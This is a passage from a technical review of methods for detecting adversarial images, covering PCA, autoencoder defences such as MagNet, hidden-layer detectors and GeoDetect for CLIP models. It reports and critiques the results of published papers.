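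Gupte and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider range of attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for ResNet-18. Detection accuracy is the share of clean and adversarial images that a small neural network classified correctly from their $(k, p)$ points. The last two columns give the share of attacked images for which each of two simple repairs recovers the true label. One repair takes the first new label that appears as components are removed, and the other takes the label that the network ranks second on the attacked image.

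| Attack | Setting | Detection accuracy | First new label is correct | Second-ranked label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | – | 99.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 82.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 77.0% | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 72.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 70.5% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 84.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

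Gupte and colleagues call the original results "highly optimistic" and note that Jere and colleagues did not report their attack settings. The Carlini–Wagner attack was almost perfectly detectable, but PGD and FGSM were much harder to detect. A simpler detector, logistic regression, did even worse on PGD at 0.05, with 58.5% accuracy.

The last column suggests why. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually stops when the wrong label is just ahead of the true one, so removing a little detail is enough to restore the true label. PGD runs for all its steps, and FGSM disturbs the scores of many labels at once. The $(k, p)$ point therefore probably measures how close an image is to the decision boundary more than anything about its principal components. DeepFool fits this explanation less well. It also looks for a nearby boundary, but the true label ranked second on only 8.8% of its images.

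*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) directly tests whether an image is close to the decision boundary. The detector again uses dataset-wide PCA. It adds random noise to the low-variance coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image, rebuilds the image and reclassifies it. If the label changes in any of several attempts, the detector flags the image. The paper reports that the detector outperformed a competing method, but notes that random noise may not push an image in the right direction to cross the boundary.

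Both methods should do worse against an attacker who goes well past the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack can be set to continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation, which may be easier to detect with the whitening detector unless the attacker keeps it within the leading components.

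## Can an autoencoder expose adversarial images?

An autoencoder's curved surface might follow the data manifold more closely than PCA's flat sheet, leaving less natural variation for an attack to hide in. An autoencoder can be used to look for an attack in three ways: plotting the code at the bottleneck, measuring the reconstruction error, or running the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and comparing the predictions. An attack that doesn't show up with one method can be obvious with another.

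### Plotting the bottleneck code

An encoder that turns a 784-pixel digit into two numbers has to give many different images the same code. Every digit has at least 782 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the code essentially unchanged. For an optimal linear autoencoder, these are exactly the directions that PCA drops.

A nonlinear encoder can be highly sensitive to changes in some directions, so a small perturbation may move an image's dot further than it would in a PCA plot. But training on natural images does not optimize the encoder to separate attacked images from clean ones, and the dot may well land among those of other natural images. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, warn that anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data, which makes distances and densities among codes an unreliable test.

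They also warn that colouring the code map by reconstruction error can mislead. The colour at each point shows how well the autoencoder rebuilds an artificial image decoded from that point. A real image with the same code can have a very different error.

### How far an attack can move the reconstruction error

Let $r(x)$ be the reconstruction of an image $x$, and let $E(x) = \|x - r(x)\|_2$ be its reconstruction error. Suppose the reconstruction map has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that the reconstructions of two images a distance $d$ apart are never more than $Ld$ apart. After an attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ of length $d$, the difference between the image and its reconstruction is

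$$x+\delta-r(x+\delta) = \big(x-r(x)\big) + \delta - \big(r(x+\delta)-r(x)\big).$$

The first term has length $E(x)$, the second has length $d$, and the third has length at most $Ld$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|E(x+\delta)-E(x)| \leq (1+L)\,d.$$

Whether a change of this size is noticeable depends on how much the error varies among clean images. If clean errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the AUC can be at most

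$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+L)\,d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. An attack reaches this value only if it raises every image's error by the full amount.

If, for illustration, $L = 1$ and $s = 1$ for CIFAR-10, a detector's AUC could be at most 59% for the Carlini–Wagner perturbations, which have an average length of 0.169. For a perturbation of length 1.74, the longest that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows, the maximum AUC is over 99%, though a detector may not get near it.

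The actual change can be much smaller than the bound. PCA with 98 components keeps 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10, which leaves a typical reconstruction error of about $\sqrt{0.1 \times 192} \approx 4.4$. As in the toy example, a perturbation nearly perpendicular to the existing difference between an image and its reconstruction adds little to the length of that difference. Even if PCA drops such a perturbation entirely, one of length 0.169 raises the error by only about 0.003, and one of length 1.74 by about 0.33.

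A wider bottleneck lowers the reconstruction error on clean images but also preserves more of the adversarial perturbation. At the extreme, an autoencoder that copies its input perfectly has zero error on every image, clean or attacked. A good detector would have to reconstruct natural detail and discard adversarial detail, but ordinary training on clean images rewards only reconstruction.

The bound is also uninformative for an autoencoder with a large $L$. Such an autoencoder's reconstructions can change sharply after a small perturbation, which may expose a careless attack but also gives a careful attacker more control over the error.

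### Why comparing predictions can work better

An attacker chooses a perturbation for its effect on the classifier. On CIFAR-10, if the classifier's score is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation along the score's gradient changes the score about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same length. If reconstruction removes the perturbation, the score changes back by about as much, even though the pixels hardly change.

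In the second version of the toy example, PCA reconstructs each input with all 100 small coordinates set to zero. The classifier's scores before and after reconstruction therefore differ by $\sum_i w_i$, the sum that gave an AUC of over 99%. The reconstruction error is the length of the dropped part, which gave an AUC of only about 74%.

The comparison misses an adversarial image if the perturbation survives reconstruction, as it would if the attacker had kept it within the leading components. The classifier then makes the same mistake on both the image and its reconstruction, so the predictions agree. Reconstruction can also cause false alarms by removing natural detail that the classifier needs, which changes its prediction on a clean image.

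### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined the two tests in a defence that learns only from clean images. MagNet processes an image in up to three steps:

1. It reconstructs the image and rejects it if the reconstruction error is above a threshold.
2. On CIFAR-10, it also rejects the image if the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction differ too much.
3. It passes the reconstruction of any remaining image to the classifier in place of the original. Meng and Chen call the autoencoder that does this the reformer.

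The second step compares two lists of label probabilities, $p$ for the image and $q$ for its reconstruction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

Here $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/m_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A confident classifier may give one label almost 100% probability both times, which hides changes in the underlying logits. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

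Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three layers of small filters and no narrow bottleneck, and they trained it to remove mild random noise. It therefore works more like a noise filter than a map of the data manifold.

The table shows some of MagNet's results against an attacker unaware of the defense. Accuracy with MagNet is the share of attacked images that MagNet either rejects or classifies correctly, so it is not a detection rate.

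| Data | Attack | Accuracy without MagNet | Accuracy with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, L∞ limit 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative, L2 limit 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative, L2 limit 0.5 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels | 0.0% | 77.5% |

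MagNet lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%. On MNIST, where it used only the reconstruction error and the reformer, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1%.

The results fit the bound. An FGSM perturbation with an L∞ limit of 0.025 can have an L2 norm of 1.39, more than five times the limit of the iterative attack that MagNet handled worst. Meng and Chen say that the error test weakens when reconstruction errors are small, and they found that comparing predictions was more sensitive to powerful attacks. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), also concludes that reconstruction error alone works only against large perturbations.

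The Carlini–Wagner attack makes small changes, but MagNet still defended well against its L2 version because the reformer often restores the correct label. When Meng and Chen set the attack to push images further past the decision boundary, the reformer became less effective and the detectors more effective. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dipped at intermediate settings, where the perturbation was large enough to survive reconstruction but often too small to detect. Even there, accuracy stayed above 80%, as it did at every other setting of that attack.

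*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that MagNet is less effective against attacks that minimise the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values), even if the attacker does not know about MagNet.

MagNet also failed against attackers who took it into account. Meng and Chen reported that accuracy fell to about zero when the attack targeted the exact reformer in use. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner fooled the full defence on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images without access to its exact parameters (*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, 2017). On CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 0.30 to 0.45.

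### Training the autoencoder to match predictions

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that the usual training objective is wrong for this task. An autoencoder that learns to copy pixels will try to copy the adversarial ones too, and its output stays so close to the input that the same perturbation may still work. They instead keep the classifier $M$ fixed and train the autoencoder to minimise

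$$D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(r(x))\big)$$

on clean images. The reconstruction must produce the same prediction as the original but need not look like it, and on CIFAR-10 it resembles noise. The idea is that a perturbation designed for one part of pixel space will not work after the autoencoder has moved the image to another. The same divergence also serves as the suspicion score.

They compared this objective with ordinary training on squared reconstruction error. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after a Carlini–Wagner attack by someone unaware of the defence:

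| Data and classifier | No attack | No defence | Trained to copy pixels | Trained to match predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.6% | 10.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |

The prediction-matching autoencoder clearly did better on CIFAR-10, but the low figure of 16.5% probably has a different cause from the one Vacanti and Van Looveren propose. With the pixel-copying autoencoder, ResNet-56 had almost the same accuracy after every attack, including exactly 16.15% for three sizes of FGSM. If surviving perturbations caused the errors, accuracy should depend more on the attack. More likely, the copies are too blurry for ResNet-56 whether or not the input was attacked, because the autoencoder compresses 3,072 values to 40. Training on predictions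 would also solve this problem, because it teaches the autoencoder to preserve the information the classifier uses.

The prediction-matching autoencoder detected Carlini–Wagner attacks with an AUC of 99.9% on MNIST and about 98.4% on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 93.0% against Carlini–Wagner and 88.8% against SLIDE, an iterative attack based on the L1 norm. The software guide *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, from Seldon, where Vacanti and Van Looveren worked, sets the detection threshold so that 5% of clean images exceed it. It notes that clean images can also score highly if the classifier already mislabels them.

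The score also rises for ordinary damage. Vacanti and Van Looveren tested photographs with added noise, blur and changes in brightness. Images that the classifier then got wrong scored about three to six times as high, on average, as those whose predicted label had not changed. A high score can therefore help catch mistakes, but it is evidence of an unstable prediction, not proof that the image was attacked or lies outside the natural distribution.

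When the attacker knew about the autoencoder, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 76.7% for Carlini–Wagner and 72.7% for SLIDE. However, the attacker tried only to change the classifier's prediction on the reconstructed image. The classifier still labelled over 90% of the attacked images correctly before reconstruction, so the experiment does not test an attacker who both fools the classifier and avoids detection.

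### Can an autoencoder rebuild what it has never seen?

Reconstruction-error detectors assume that an autoencoder rebuilds its training data well and everything else badly. Bouman and Heskes show that this can fail even for PCA. Any point on the flat sheet of the leading components has the form $P_mc$, relative to the average, and its reconstruction is

$$P_mP_m^T(P_mc) = P_mc,$$

because the columns of $P_m$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The reconstruction error is therefore zero, however far the point is from the data. For the two-pixel camera, an image at (30, 30) relative to the average is about 14 standard deviations out along the leading component, but PCA rebuilds it perfectly. The much more ordinary image at (3, 1) has an error of $\sqrt{2}$.

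Nonlinear autoencoders can have the same problem. Outside the region of the training data, a network with ReLU units may reach a point beyond which no unit switches on or off. From there the network is linear, and its reconstruction error can stay low far from the data. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, reduced the problem in Bouman and Heskes's small two-dimensional examples. But when the data formed two separate clusters, an autoencoder with sigmoid units still had low error in part of the gap between them.

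They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a point away from the codes of the training digits, which produced an image that shared features with those digits but did not resemble any of them. Its reconstruction loss was 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every training digit. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 gave a similar result for a blend of the two, with a loss of 0.022 against at least 1.61.

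Images with low reconstruction error are easy to find because the decoder can generate them. If the encoder maps a decoded image back to its original code, the decoder will reproduce the image and the error will be zero. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) also warns, in the case of MagNet, that a low reconstruction error does not mean an input is close to the legitimate data.

The failure appeared in only some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Regions of low error sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Some unfamiliar images that the autoencoder rebuilt well were also reasonable, such as a 1 drawn at an unusual slant. Bouman and Heskes are concerned that someone with only normal data cannot tell in advance which anomalies a trained autoencoder will miss.

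Their images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they are not small changes to natural images and there is no classifier to fool. The bound limits how far a small perturbation can raise or lower the error, so an attacker could not usually turn a photograph with an ordinary error into one with almost none. But to avoid detection, the attacker only has to keep the error within the range of clean images.

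### Rebuilding adversarial patches

Experiments on adversarial patches test whether compression preserves the harmful part of an attack. A patch is a conspicuous pattern that covers part of an object, so it need not be a small perturbation. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained 375 patches to hide people from YOLOv7, a network that locates objects in images. They fitted PCA to the patches themselves, rebuilt each patch from the leading components and put the rebuilt patches back on the people.

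They measured the effect by mean average precision (mAP), which rises towards a maximum of 1 as a detector finds more people and makes fewer false detections. Without patches, YOLOv7 scored 0.73, and plain grey patches made almost no difference. The original patches lowered the score to 0.46. Patches rebuilt from two components lowered it to 0.63, those from eight to 0.58, and those from 256 to 0.51. Two components therefore preserved over a third of the damage, but even 256 did not preserve all of it.

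When Bayer and colleagues fitted PCA to only two patches and used it to rebuild all 375, the score fell to 0.52, almost as far as with 256 components. The rebuilt patches resembled the two training patches. They were harmful because of what was in that training data, even when they were poor copies of their inputs.

*Traversing the subspace of adversarial patches* (Bayer et al., 2025) compared PCA with autoencoders and other compression methods. It used a different evaluation, in which the score was 0.96 without patches and 0.84 with grey ones, so the fair baseline is 0.84. The original patches lowered the score to 0.57. Patches rebuilt from 64 principal components gave 0.70, while those rebuilt by two kinds of autoencoder gave 0.73 and 0.72. Bayer and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated methods had no advantage over PCA, but the autoencoders came close to PCA with a bottleneck of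 only two numbers per patch, compared with PCA's 64.

Closeness to the original in a t-SNE plot did not guarantee that a patch was harmful. Patches rebuilt with Isomap, which tries to preserve distances along a curved surface, were on average much closer to their originals than those rebuilt with PCA, but the closest Isomap patches lowered the score only to 0.77.

These experiments fitted every method to attacks, whereas a detector would normally learn from clean images, so they do not show that an autoencoder trained on photographs would rebuild a patch. But if attacks get into the training data, an autoencoder can learn to rebuild their harmful features and fail to flag them as unusual.

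### When the autoencoder is the target

Some security systems use the autoencoder itself as the detector. It learns to rebuild normal network traffic, and the system raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high. An attacker therefore tries to disguise malicious traffic so that its error stays below the threshold.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies an attack called PANDA on traffic from smart-home devices. PANDA encodes 235 packets as an image, with one row of 235 bits per packet. It uses FGSM to change only the first 32 columns, which record the time since the previous packet, so addresses, ports and packet lengths stay the same.

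Their first detector ignores the total error and looks at where it falls. If $R_{ij}$ is the absolute reconstruction error at row $i$ and column $j$, the suspicion score is the share of the error in the timing columns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{32}\sum_i R_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{235}\sum_i R_{ij}}.$$

An even spread would give 32/235, or about 14%. Unaltered camera traffic averaged 3.7% and attacked traffic about 32%, with the threshold between them at 16%. The detector caught 99.7% of 39,058 attacked images and falsely flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones.

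The detector did worse than that average in some cases. For one smart bulb, it caught only 28% of disguised port scans and 24% of disguised service scans. It missed 111 attacked images in total, so these two cases included at most about 150 images, too few to affect the overall rate much.

The second detector is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing bits of unaltered traffic. It caught 98.6% of 1,342 attacked samples with one false alarm. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested it on traffic saved to a file and read back, which rounds times to whole microseconds. The rounding undid much of the attack and returned the original system's reconstruction error almost to its pre-attack value. The second detector therefore found signs of tampering even in traffic that may no longer have evaded the original system.

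Both detectors benefit from checking the timing that the attack alters. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed an attacker unaware of the detectors, tested only FGSM-based attacks, and acknowledge that changes to other packet fields might go unnoticed. Their description of the attack is also inconsistent, because low reconstruction error counts as benign but their formula for the perturbation increases the error. The results are therefore better evidence that the detectors recognise altered timing than that they stop successful evasion.

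*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) trains an autoencoder on the SHAP values of clean traffic to avoid depending on a particular part of the input. SHAP values estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction. An attack that barely changes the traffic may still change those contributions, and the autoencoder should then reconstruct the SHAP values poorly. Other detectors train autoencoders on the activations of a network's inner layers for a similar reason.

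## Are attacks easier to see in a network's hidden layers?

A perturbation that is almost invisible in the pixels must substantially change the activations somewhere in the hidden layers to change the network's output. Detectors that use the hidden layers look for this change.

### From a tiny change to a different label

Let $h$ be the hidden representation just before the logits, and suppose the network computes the logit of label $c$ as $w_c^Th$. If the true label $y$ leads a wrong label $t$ by $s$, an attack that puts $t$ ahead has to move the representation by some $\Delta h$ with $(w_t - w_y)^T\Delta h > s$. It follows that

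$$\|\Delta h\|_2 > \frac{s}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2}.$$

This minimum is the same however small the change was in pixels. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, attribute the growth to the layers' Lipschitz constants, which they say exceed 1 in practice. Ten layers that each stretched a perturbation by a factor of 1.5 would make it about 58 times as long. The product of the constants is an upper bound on the growth, reached when every layer stretches the perturbation as far as it can. Random noise usually grows much less than this, but an attack follows the gradient towards directions in which the perturbation grows.

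However, a large movement in a hidden layer doesn't have to end somewhere unusual. Suppose the last hidden layer outputs two numbers, cats cluster around (4, 0), dogs cluster around (0, 4), both clusters have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and the network picks the label with the larger coordinate. An attack that moves a cat image to (1.9, 2.1) leaves it between the clusters, more than five standard deviations from the centre of either. A stronger attack that moves it to (0, 4) puts it at the centre of the dog cluster, where it looks like a typical dog to a detector that uses only this layer. A stronger attack can therefore be harder to detect in the last hidden layer, even though it is usually easier to detect in pixels.

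Attacked images move toward the wrong class in deeper layers, but how far they move depends on the attack. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) classified attacked images by their nearest neighbours at successive layers and found that accuracy fell with depth, as the images moved in among the wrong classes. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) counted how many neighbours came from the original class and how many from the predicted one. In the first layers, most came from the original class. After several layers of a CIFAR-10 network, almost all the neighbours of images attacked under an L∞ limit came from the predicted class. Images from L1 and L2 attacks often still had more neighbours from the original class near the last hidden layer, probably because these attacks tend to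 stop soon after the label flips.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) examined the 75 training images nearest to each input at each layer. In the lower layers, the neighbours of attacked images had a wider mix of labels than those of clean images, which could help reveal an attack. According to the paper, an attack whose neighbours mostly belong to the wrong class is less likely to be detected and more likely to fool other networks. An attacker can aim for this by altering an image so that its activations at an inner layer match those of an image from another class, as in an attack described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

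Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that measures how densely training images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80% of the time. By this measure, the attacked image usually fit its false class better than the original fit its true one. Clusters in real networks evidently don't always have empty space between them.

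### PCA on an inner layer

Li and Li (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They fitted it jointly to 50,000 clean photographs and 4,000 adversarial ones made with the attack of Szegedy and colleagues. Along the first two components, the adversarial images fell within the range of the clean ones, mostly near the centre. Along some of the last components, some adversarial images were five to ten standard deviations from the centre.

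Attacked images varied less than clean ones along the first 500 to 700 components and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500. Li and Li connect the lower variation along the first components with weaker evidence for every label. A clean photograph had on average one label with a logit above 20, but only about one in a hundred attacked photographs had any. The network still assigned over 90% confidence to the wrong label because the other logits had fallen even further.

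A classifier trained on the low-variance components separated the two groups with 99% accuracy. Li and Li decided against using it because those components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces there with little effect on the attack. The narrower spread along the leading components is harder to use for detection because it appears only across thousands of images, and any single attacked image looks ordinary.

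Li and Li avoided this problem by treating each image as a sample of many points. At a convolutional layer, every position in the image has its own vector of filter outputs. They summarised these vectors by their normalised PCA coefficients, extreme values and percentiles, then trained a linear classifier on the summaries at each layer. On VGG-16, the single-layer classifiers were between 71% and 84% accurate. A cascade of them, in which each classifier passes on only the images it flags as possible attacks, reached 90.7%.

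Carlini and Wagner report that the first stage of this cascade had an 80% true positive rate with no false positives on the original attack. Li and Li report instead that it identified more than 80% of the *normal* images with 100% precision. The first stage did much worse on Carlini and Wagner's own attack, even after they retrained it on images from that attack. Its true positive rate was 62% at a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10, whereas guessing would make the two rates equal.

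The datasets changed along with the attack, so the stronger attack may not account for the whole drop. Carlini and Wagner give a cleaner comparison for another detector, a small neural network that takes its input from an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It detected 99% of images from FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map attack. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version they could train detected 81%, with 28% false positives.

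They also give false positive rates of 92% and 98% for Li and Li's full cascade, but these figures are doubtful. In their description, the cascade rejects an image if any stage flags it, so false positives accumulate from stage to stage. Li and Li's cascade instead accepts an image as soon as one stage classifies it as normal, so false positives become rarer with every stage.

### An autoencoder at each of several layers

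Wójcik and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on clean activations at the end of each block of layers in two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet. Training also pushed the codes towards a normal distribution centred on zero. For each autoencoder, they interpreted the reconstruction error as distance from the manifold and the code's distance from zero as position within it.

As they increased the size of an attack, the reconstruction error changed more than the code length. They conclude that movement off the manifold dominates movement along it. However, code length is a weak measure of movement along the manifold, because it misses even a large move, such as from the cats to the dogs, if the code stays the same distance from zero. The firmer result is that reconstruction error was more useful than code length for detecting attacks.

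Depth also mattered, and the best layer for detection varied by attack. FGSM images left the clean region early, and the layer after the first block was the most informative. Images from DeepFool, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack stayed in that region for several layers and were detectable in the last layers. The table shows detection AUCs on CIFAR-10, first for a detector trained on examples of the same attack and then for one trained only on clean data.

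| Attack | DenseNet, trained on the attack | DenseNet, clean data only | ResNet-34, trained on the attack | ResNet-34, clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 94.2% | 97.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 65.3% | 86.4% | 78.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.8% | 68.2% | 95.0% | 74.3% |

The detectors trained on attacks used the full codes, but giving them only the two summary numbers lowered their average AUC by only 0.01. So most of their advantage over the clean-only detectors comes from having seen the attack. As in the second version of the toy example, the hidden layers separate attacked from clean images, but clean data alone don't show which direction separates them. The test was also slightly unfair to the clean-only detectors, because it counted images with added random noise as normal and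 they had never seen such images.

### GeoDetect

Most of this work concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies models that match images with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a vector called an embedding. ALBEF and TCL add a third encoder that combines the two embeddings into a joint representation.

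These models' embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which, like the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the data use. It was lower for these models than for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Clean embeddings therefore leave many directions almost empty, and an attack that moves an embedding along those directions should stand out.

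GeoDetect compares an image's embedding $z$ with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean ones. Write $r_j$ for the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour in the batch. The paper tries four scores:

- **Nearest neighbours.** The average distance to the $k$ closest clean embeddings, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k r_j$, with $k = 10$.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).** An estimate of how quickly neighbours accumulate as a ball around $z$ expands, $k \big/ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln(r_{\max}/r_j)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest of the $k$ distances.
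- **Mahalanobis distance.** The distance from the clean average $\mu$ after whitening, $\sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$.
- **Kernel density.** The height at $z$ of a smooth density built by placing a small bell curve on each clean embedding. Here a low value is suspicious.

LID is the least intuitive of the four scores. Doubling the radius of a ball doubles the number of points inside it if the data lie along a line, quadruples it in a plane, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. LID estimates $d$ from the distances to a point's nearest neighbours. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of about 1.7, while four at distances 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give about 26. An embedding far from all the clean ones is roughly equally far from each of them, so its LID is high. With CLIP, GeoDetect uses 100 neighbours from a batch of 128, so the estimate is not very local. It also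 combines the LIDs of several layers with a logistic regression trained on attacked images, whereas the other three scores use only the output of the image encoder.

#### Theory and measurements

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues support the scores with a theorem. If clean embeddings lie within $\alpha$ of a manifold and an attacked one lies more than $3\alpha$ away from it, then the attacked embedding is on average further from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding would be. This isn't true of manifolds in general. If the manifold is a circle of radius 1, two random points on it are about 1.27 apart on average, but the centre, which is well off the manifold, is only 1 away from every point on it. The proof also relies on bell-shaped distributions and on an idealised attacker who maximises the difference from clean embeddings, whereas a real attacker wants to change the model's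 output. The evidence for GeoDetect is therefore mostly experimental.

The measurements compare clean and attacked ImageNet photographs in a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

- The attacked embeddings put more of their energy, or squared length, into the directions that clean embeddings use least.
- They had larger errors when rebuilt from the ten leading components of clean data.
- The distributions of clean and attacked embeddings also differed along individual leading components, most of all along the first 20.

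The last result clearly differs from the pixel experiments, where an attack barely showed in the leading components. In CLIP, even a plot of the leading components might show a difference between the two groups. The choice of attack probably contributes to this result. These attacks target the embedding itself, with ten steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255, and may push it much further than an attack that stops once the label changes.

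#### Near-perfect scores and a blind spot

With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, all four scores separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 100%. They did almost as well on ImageNet, as the table shows. A baseline that uses only how confidently CLIP matches an image to a class name reached 86.1% on the same ImageNet attack.

| Score, on ImageNet | CLIP, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, fused representation attacked |
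|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.7% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| LID | 99.3% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6% | 99.9% | 81.4% |
| Kernel density | 98.7% | 96.8% | 66.8% |

Detection is much worse in the last column. That attack still perturbs the image, but it is designed to change the output of the encoder that combines image and text. The image embedding doesn't have to become unusual, and three of the four scores use only that embedding. The nearest-neighbour score has an AUC of 51.9%, which is close to guessing. To catch 95% of the attacked images, the detector would have to flag about 94% of the clean ones.

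The same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 left every score above 99%, so a detector that does very well on an easy dataset can fail on a harder one. In image–text retrieval, the model finds the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. For this task on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour AUC for TCL under the fused attack was 33%. An AUC that far below 50% means that the attacked images typically had closer clean neighbours than the clean images did.

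#### When the attack includes the score

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the model and the suspicion score. The attack subtracts a multiple of this score from its objective, so it moves the image's embedding while keeping it near those of clean images. The attacker and the detector use different batches of clean images to compute the score. The table gives AUCs on Flickr30k for attacks on the image embedding.

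| Model | Nearest neighbours, unaware attacker | Nearest neighbours, adaptive attacker | LID, unaware attacker | LID, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 100.00% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |

The paper concludes that GeoDetect "remains robust under this challenging setting". These figures don't support that for nearest neighbours, where detection falls to chance on two of the four models and loses most of its advantage over chance on the others. The claim is more defensible for LID on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, where the AUC stayed between 84% and 95% across all models and attacks. But on Flickr30k, LID's AUC for the transformer version of CLIP fell to 31.56%, which means the adaptive attack made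 its images look more normal than untouched ones. The attacker used a fixed weight of 0.1 for the suspicion score, and tuning that weight for each model could only help the attacker.

#### An outside test at a low false positive rate

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, adapted the LID version of GeoDetect to another CLIP model and used a more practical measure than AUC, the share of adversarial images it catches when it may flag only one clean image in a thousand. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even if the few strangest clean images score above most attacks. Against five attacks with an L∞ limit of 3/255, the detector caught between 13% and 27% of adversarial images. The perturbations were smaller than in the original experiments, and none of the attackers knew about the detector.

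The same detector also mistook unusual but clean images for attacks. With a threshold set on ImageNet photographs, it flagged 57% of clean satellite pictures. After Wan and Yang reset the threshold on satellite pictures, false alarms fell to 0.2%, but the share of attacks the detector caught dropped from 84% to 29%.

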